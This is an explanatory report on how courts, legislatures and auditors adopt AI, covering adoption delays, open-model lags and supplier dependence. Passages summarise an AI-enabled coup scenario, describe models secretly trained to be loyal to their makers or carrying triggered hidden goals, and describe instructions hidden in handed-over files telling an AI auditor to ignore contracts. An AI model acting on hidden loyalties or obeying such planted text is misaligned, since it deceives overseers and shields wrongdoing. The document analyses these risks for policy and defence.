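Wingate responded by requiring a second independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Looking for a copy to print is an easy way to discover that a case doesn't exist, whether or not anyone admits to using AI.

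### Judges who want wider use

Some judges think a ban is the wrong response. In Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), Allison Goddard, a magistrate judge in California who trains other judges to use AI, recommends that judges embrace the technology. Goddard adds that interns may have learned to write with AI at law school and assume that a judge's chambers will allow it. Even judges who don't want to use AI themselves therefore need to give interns clear rules.

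Xavier Rodriguez, a district judge in Texas, wrote a 130-page ruling in the usual way, then had an AI tool draft findings of fact for the same case from public court documents. Rodriguez estimates that a judge could produce and check such a ruling in two months with AI, instead of ten.

This is one judge's estimate from one case, and it's easier to assess a draft when you already know the answer. But even half that saving would help someone challenging an unlawful policy, who may be subject to it until the court rules. Rodriguez's staff must get approval for each new tool and check AI-generated content in Westlaw or Lexis.

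### Why strength is relative

An institution can get better at its work and still become a weaker check if its workload grows faster than its capacity. In the Los Angeles test, the assistant cut the time per requirement by 25.9%. If the whole review sped up by that much, the same staff could handle about 35% more requests, or about 40,500 a year instead of 30,000. But if debt buyers used AI to file 50% more claims, each claim would get less attention than before. Worledge and colleagues warn that AI may already be making it easier for debt buyers to file more.

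The most extreme version of this problem is an AI-enabled coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025) argues that a small group could seize power if it had exclusive access to AI that surpassed top human experts in strategy, weapons development and hacking. The group could run millions of copies, and nobody else would have anything comparable. Courts and legislatures could be as competent as they are now and still be far outmatched.

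In one scenario, a head of state takes control of all frontier AI development, citing national security. The ruling party then wins large majorities with AI-designed campaigns, while AI helps the leader monitor the population and choose which opponents to take to court. The leader secretly orders a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power, and uses it to justify emergency powers. By the time the leader dissolves the legislature, little effective opposition remains.

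Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the US at roughly 10% in an interview with the podcast AXRP, but called the number "very made up". One reason it isn't higher is that a company leader trying to seize power would have to decide to do something egregious, such as secretly training an AI to be loyal to them. The AI would then have to gain control of hundreds of military systems, which may be too difficult.

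Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's main remedy for exclusive access to AI capabilities is to share them with several independent bodies. How widely to share a capability depends on how dangerous it is.

- **Strategy:** ideally public, and otherwise available to auditors, company staff and board members, all political parties and foreign governments.
- **Hacking:** first for people who secure critical systems, so that they can fix weaknesses before others exploit them.
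- **AI research:** for the developer's employees and outside auditors, so that nobody can secretly build loyalties into a model.
- **Weapons development:** not shared widely, but overseen by several government bodies.

Strategic advice is the most relevant of these to courts and legislatures. An opposition party with an equally good adviser could work out where a series of apparently lawful orders was leading and challenge the first of them. But sharing a capability would do little for a legislature that took three years to start using it, and better analysis wouldn't stop someone who already had a secret army of drones.

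### Are the military and the executive ahead?

A later article, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, argues that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee how governments use AI. Military and intelligence work is often secret. The companies that supply the AI can't easily watch for abuse either, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

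The article also reports that Claude was involved in the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the conflict with Iran. The table compares the raid with other steps by the executive and by the bodies that check it.

| Date | Months since ChatGPT's launch | Step |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | 9 | Defense Department has committed over $550 million to AI contracts, and all other agencies $118 million |
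| Early 2025 | About 26 | Microsoft's version of OpenAI's models approved for secret and top secret US data |
| September 2025 | 34 | House of Representatives announces Copilot for its staff |
| December 2025 | 37 | 14% of district judges in a survey use AI at least weekly |
| January 2026 | 38 | Claude reportedly used in the raid on Maduro |

US forces were reportedly using a language model in a major operation a few months after House staff were promised an AI office assistant. This suggests that the military is ahead, but the table can't show by how many months, because the early contracts included older kinds of AI and approving a model is different from using it. None of the military entries gives a share of users to compare with the judges' 14%.

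The executive branch doesn't seem to be far ahead of the courts in using AI for everyday office work. In surveys from late 2025, about a fifth of US public-sector employees and a similar share of federal judges used AI regularly. The gap may be largest in military and intelligence work, which is the hardest for outsiders to observe.

A 2026 executive order also lets parts of the US government use frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to Forethought. That lead is short compared with the years that institutions take to adopt AI, but it could matter in a fast-moving crisis, and the government gets it again with each new model.

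AI could also remove people's ability to check power by refusing orders, which doesn't depend on any institution adopting AI. In December 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders after President Yoon declared martial law. If an army had replaced people like them with obedient AI systems, nobody would be left to refuse, even if the country's courts and legislature had excellent AI of their own.

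### Dependence on suppliers

A court or legislature that can't work without one company's AI may hesitate to rule against that company or regulate it. The company could raise its prices, withdraw the service or change the model. The institution would reduce the risk, at some extra cost, by buying from at least two suppliers and making sure staff can still do urgent work without any of them.

Software can also make it harder for a court to change how it applies the law. Several Los Angeles judges are considering applying the rules on hearsay, or second-hand evidence, more strictly in debt cases. An AI assistant could free up time for stricter checks. But someone would have to rewrite and retest the assistant's instructions, and a court that relied on an outside company for this might put off the change. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't solve this problem.

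### Hidden bias in a shared model

A single biased model could lead every institution that uses it to make the same mistake. Suppose a court, a newspaper and an audit office each have a 10% chance of missing a particular abuse. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three rely on the same model and repeat its mistakes, the chance could be as high as one in ten.

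The bias could also be deliberate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a company's leaders could train a model to be secretly loyal to them. Researchers have already built models that behave normally until a trigger makes them act on a hidden goal. A secretly loyal model might help an auditor find fraud elsewhere but not in its maker's contracts.

Ordinary bias tests could easily miss a model that misbehaves only in cases about its maker. Worledge and colleagues changed defendants' names to suggest different races and genders, and the assistant's accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. That is good evidence against racial and gender bias, but a model that favored its maker could pass the same test. Requiring citations would not solve the problem either, because they let readers check what the model reported but don't reveal documents the model left out.

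Using models from different developers would be a better safeguard, since one model may flag what another has hidden, but this requires several developers with similar capabilities. If a country merged its AI development into a single project, auditors might have to check the project's models with the project's own tools. Davidson therefore prefers several regulated projects to a single central one, though he thinks a carefully designed central project could be safer than the current lack of rules.

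### Legal power and independence

AI helps most when an institution already has the power to act but lacks the time or skill to use it well. The Los Angeles court can refuse a defective debt claim, so a tool that finds the defect can change the result. A congressional committee that can't obtain the records of a secret military programme can't use AI to analyse them. An inspector general may find proof of corruption and be dismissed before anyone acts on it.

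Many of Forethought's proposals for the US would therefore need new rules as well as better software. Government bodies would have to log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, and their systems would automatically report suspicious behaviour to a court or a congressional committee. Whistleblowers in national security would have more freedom to talk to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office would get more capacity to audit AI in that field. Congress would then need its own AI to examine the logs, because a heavily automated government could produce far more of them than congressional staff could read.

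## Does adoption take longer than the release of open models?

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model on sale (one whose developer keeps its parameters private). Most other estimates from 2026 put the gap at four to eight months. Legislatures and government agencies often took about three years to give their staff a first official AI tool, so adoption has usually taken longer than the release of a comparable open model. The wait for an open model can be longer when an institution already has a system that lets it switch models quickly.

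### How far behind are open models?

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on a general index of capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

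This method tends to give a small lag because it counts an open model that narrowly beats every older closed model as level with the next closed model, however much better that one is. For example, it puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, only 71 days behind, counting from GPT-4o's release. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* uses different tests and finds that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

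The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. In May 2026 it found that the best open models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months, or eight points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But OpenAI's models took eight months to advance roughly eight points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The same gap can therefore look like four months or eight, depending on how one converts points into time.

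Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long each task would take a person. It puts open models 4.4 months behind, which means they can handle tasks a little over half as long as closed models can.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, found a larger gap. CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model from April 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Its method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and takes the chance of a correct answer to be σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty therefore gets it right half the time. By this method, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high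 as DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

The tests that DeepSeek reported made its model look only two months behind. CAISI's estimate is probably a better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, so developers had less chance to train for them. For GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a gap of about six months, smaller than its estimate for DeepSeek's model.

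On cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's newer estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
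|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best American open model | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five subjects, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall capability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
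| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

None of these tests measures auditing or legal scrutiny, and open models may be further behind on those. Mozilla reports that on a test of finding several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model, scored 41%. An investigator needs this skill to search thousands of pages. Mozilla also reports that Claude Fable 5 beat the open model Kimi K3 by 92 rating points on a test of professional work. Under the usual rating formula, graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time.

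### Models that stay inside laboratories

These estimates are measured from a closed model's public release, but its developer has usually had it for longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). If an open model followed four months after such a release, everyone else would be ten months behind the developer.

Companies can also withhold their strongest models while selling weaker ones. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level at a leading mathematics competition but would not be released for months.

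Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered an unreleased system called Model 2. It was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff used it heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). 吕 (2026) reports in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* that the company had no plans to release it. If a developer never releases a model, outsiders have to wait until someone else builds one as good.

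It's hard to say how far ahead Model 2 was. It solved 62.8% of 449 real research problems from inside Anthropic, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. It was only about 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, with a wide margin of error. If eight points take four to eight months, 1.5 points is about three to six weeks of progress. The hidden lead may have been small in general ability and larger in AI research.

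Developers release some models to selected outsiders first. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, only to trusted people who defend computer systems. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that within about five months the open model GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open models, and their main concern was GLM-5.3's weak safeguards.

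Unreleased models could get further ahead of public ones if AI takes over more AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of such research internal, while only 20% expected a public release. Companies could then use these internal models to build their successors faster. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that no outsider can scrutinise the choices that determine which models the public gets and when. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the capabilities of unreleased models are especially hard to assess.

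The public gap of three to eight months, plus up to six months of internal use, gives a release lag of roughly three to 14 months. The low end fits a government department that buys the same models as everyone else at about the same time, and the high end fits a company using its own models.

### A simple model of the delay

The time to an effective check, counted from when the leading actor gains a capability, can be written as:

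Time to a check = max(*R*, *P*) + *V* + *U* + *A*

- *R* is the release lag.
- *P* is preparation that needs no particular model, such as finding money, writing rules and giving staff basic training.
- *V* is the time to approve the specific model.
- *U* is the time until staff use it for oversight.
- *A* is the time the institution then takes to act, for example by ruling, holding a hearing or publishing.

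The formula uses the larger of *R* and *P*, not their sum, because an institution can prepare while it waits for a model. The table shows the calculation for three invented institutions, with all times in months.

| Institution | *R* | *P* | *V* | *U* | *A* | Total | Total with instant release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | 6 | 24 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 39 | 39 |
| Prepared | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 21 | 15 |
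| Has a pre-approved platform | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 10.5 | 4.5 |

The unprepared institution gains nothing from an instant release because it would still need two years to prepare. The other two would each adopt six months sooner. For the institution with a pre-approved platform that lets it add new models quickly, the release lag accounts for more than half of the total delay.

In general, instant release saves *R* − *P* months if *R* is larger than *P*, and otherwise saves nothing. Preparation can save much more. An unprepared institution that got a pre-approved platform would cut its delay by 28.5 months, almost five times the most that instant release could save in these examples.

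The first result holds only if the institution prepares before it can get the model. Institutions mostly started preparing for chatbots after they were released. The English judiciary issued its first guidance 13 months after ChatGPT's launch, and the US House of Representatives barred Copilot 16 months after it. If an institution only starts preparing when a model arrives, *R* and *P* add together. The unprepared institution then needs 45 months, and instant release saves it six. Institutions now know that better chatbots are coming and can prepare for them. But they may again wait to see a new kind of system, such as an agent that acts across several databases, before they write rules for it.

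### How realistic are the numbers?

The evidence from earlier sections supports some of the assumptions better than others.

| Term | Assumed, in months | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | 6 | 3 to 8 months for open models, plus up to 6 months of internal use |
| *P* | 24 or 0 | 18 to 30 months for new money in a US agency's budget |
| *V* | 6 or 0.5 | Almost 8 months for ChatGPT's first mid-level US authorisation, and under a month for GPT-5.5 inside it |
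| *U* | 6 or 1 | 22% of staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions saved an hour a week six months after all staff got Copilot |
| *A* | 3 | At most 2 months for ProPublica's investigation of the grants list, and more than 15 for the Mississippi schools case |

The weakest assumption is *U*, the time staff take to move from using AI for emails to using it for oversight, which nobody seems to have measured. The National Audit Office's timetable makes two years plausible for a cautious auditor. With *U* at 24 months, the institution with a pre-approved platform needs 33.5 months, and the release lag is less than a fifth of that.

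A slow court has a similar effect. If *A* is 15 months, as in a case like Mississippi's, the same institution needs 22.5 months, and a faster model release removes only about a quarter of the wait. A longer release lag has the opposite effect. If *R* is ten months, as in the GPT-4 example, and the other terms keep their original values, the total is 14.5 months and instant release would save more than two thirds of it.

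Two real cases come close to the fastest row. The *New York Times* published prize-winning work that had used GPT-5 within five months of the model's release, so *V*, *U* and *A* together took at most that long. Waiting for an equally capable open model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, would have taken eight months by CAISI's estimate. For a newsroom that quick, the open-model gap is longer than all the other steps combined, which is a good reason to buy the closed model.

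The other case is CAISI itself. It downloaded GLM-5.2, ran it on its own cloud servers and dated its report 22 days after the model's release. The report includes a figure from nine days after that date, so a month is a safer estimate. Most audit offices could not work that fast, since CAISI employs specialists and testing models is its job. But the case shows that a public body with the right staff and servers can put an open model to serious use within weeks.

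### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption is the bottleneck for AI in general. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate processes. People and organisations have to change how they work before they get most of the benefit, and better models do not automatically speed up that change.

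One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is the electrification of factories. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. To gain more, they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around many smaller motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. They point out that many people can use a technology without using it much. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

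This describes most courts and newsrooms well. Many judges and journalists have used AI, but mostly for tasks such as research and transcription.

The argument applies less well to small teams. ProPublica's reporters used a model to read 3,400 grants without having to redesign their newsroom. Individual use can also grow quickly, as it has among the public. So Narayanan and Kapoor give a good reason to expect a long *P* for a first adoption and a long *U* for anything that changes how an institution works, but less reason to expect a long delay each time an institution gets a better model.

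Slow adoption would also hold back the people these institutions check. A ministry would need years to reorganise around AI before it could overwhelm auditors with complex contracts. That makes the problem less urgent in most of government but offers little protection against a leader with a few trusted aides. They could use AI to draft hundreds of orders without reorganising anything.

### Shadow use and quick upgrades

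An opposition legislator who puts a ministry's published accounts into a chatbot needs no official preparation or approval. If *P* and *V* are both zero and *U* is one month, the total is 6 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 10 months, slightly less than for the institution with a pre-approved platform, so the claim that adoption takes longest is wrong for this kind of work.

This doesn't work for confidential documents, and the results may need more checking, which lengthens *A*. A court can't rely on a clerk's personal chatbot for a figure, and a committee has to find a figure in the original documents before publishing it.

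Quick upgrades also weaken the claim for official use. US agencies can now get a newer model inside an approved product with little or no extra wait, so many of them have moved from the second row of the table towards the third. The Los Angeles court's AI clerk combines models from three companies, which should make each one easier to replace. As more institutions finish adopting their first AI tools, the release lag will account for a larger share of the remaining delay. This will happen first in well-funded bodies such as the US House and later, if at all, in parliaments with no official tools.

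### Losing access to a commercial model

An institution that has adopted AI can lose access to it. According to the IPU, one parliament at the Rome meeting said a commercial model had been switched off with little warning. The IPU did not name the parliament, the model or the reason, so this may have been an ordinary product retirement. Whatever the reason, an investigation that depended on the model would have stopped.

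The institution then has to repeat some of the steps in the formula. In the examples, approving another model and getting staff to use it for oversight would take the prepared institution up to 12 months and the one with a pre-approved platform about six weeks. IPU reports that the advice from Rome was to map these dependencies, plan for disruption and make sure work can move from one system to another. The participants thought complete technological independence was unrealistic.

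A government can also cut off a supplier. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, after the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1. A California court had earlier found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

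The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department, so a decision like this could take a tool away from the person investigating it, even though the Pentagon did not aim this one at its watchdogs. An executive that wanted to slow an investigation could use the same power deliberately and cite national security.

The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That argument would apply to many closed models, since the supplier usually controls the servers or the updates. It is much weaker for open weights, because the developer can't change a copy someone has already downloaded.

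### When running an open model helps

An institution that self-hosts an open model, meaning it runs the model on machines it controls, can keep its documents from the developer. AISI notes that the developer also can't withdraw or alter the model. These advantages matter most for leaked files, sealed evidence, and investigations of the AI supplier or of a government that could pressure the supplier. An auditor may also want to repeat an analysis two years later with exactly the same model, which is difficult if the supplier has retired it.

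Open models can also be useful in an emergency. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. As an AI company, though, Hugging Face already knew how to run the model, which a court would have to learn first.

Self-hosting usually makes the first adoption slower. In a survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, projects using open models reached working products 12 percentage points less often than those using closed ones. Developers most often named computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%) as obstacles. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla supports open-source AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these difficulties. The survey covered software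 developers, and most audit offices and small parliaments have fewer technical staff than a software company.

The best open models also need expensive machines. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an office computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a good consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. A small newsroom with one such card might therefore have a release lag of up to 12 months instead of three to eight. For an otherwise fully prepared institution, a 12-month lag would raise the total from 10.5 months to 16.5.

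An institution can rent servers instead, as CAISI did. It then depends on a cloud company but can move the same model elsewhere if that company withdraws. Smaller bodies could share the cost, and the officials in Rome suggested that parliaments explore shared infrastructure. The fees for open models can be low. At advertised prices in mid-2026, a long cybersecurity test that cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would have cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These figures use the developers' own prices for running the models, so an institution whose own servers often sit idle could pay far more per task.

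Open models can also be easier to manipulate through the documents they read. A company under investigation could hide instructions in the files it hands over, telling an AI agent to ignore certain contracts. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 against similar attacks. None of the publicly known ones worked, but when CAISI kept developing new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood them for less time than the American closed models did. Checking a sample of the files by hand is therefore even more important with an open model.

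It probably makes sense for most institutions to use a commercial model for everyday work and public records, and to keep an open one ready for the most sensitive cases. The open model shortens the delay only if the institution has approved it and practised with it beforehand. Otherwise, an institution that loses its commercial model in a crisis would have to start adopting another in the middle of it.

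### What a ban on Chinese models would change

Many of the strongest and most popular open models are Chinese. Mozilla reports that Chinese open models took seven of the top ten places by volume in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. It also reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against one. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

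Based on Raschka's figures, losing access to Chinese models on 3 December 2026 would have increased the lag of the best available open model from about three months to about six. An institution with a pre-approved platform that relied on open models would then need 10.5 months for adoption instead of 7.5. An unprepared one would need 39 months either way.

The delay could easily be longer. Amazon had released Ergo only two days before Raschka's comparison, so the best American open model was presumably further behind in November. If Amazon stopped releasing its models, the gap would grow again. An institution already using a Chinese model would also have to replace it, repeating *V* and *U*.

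There are reasons for a ban even when an institution runs the model itself, because running it locally can stop documents from reaching the developer but can't remove a bias or hidden behaviour that the developer trained into it. An institution that checks a government's dealings with China should be especially wary of a Chinese model. A narrower rule could forbid sending official data to services in China but allow people to run tested copies on isolated machines. This would address the data risk and keep the models available, but someone would still have to test them for hidden behaviour.

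A full ban would also leave American watchdogs with fewer independent models for checking American companies. An auditor investigating Amazon's government cloud contracts, for example, might have to choose between a commercial model that runs on Amazon's servers and an open model that Amazon trained.
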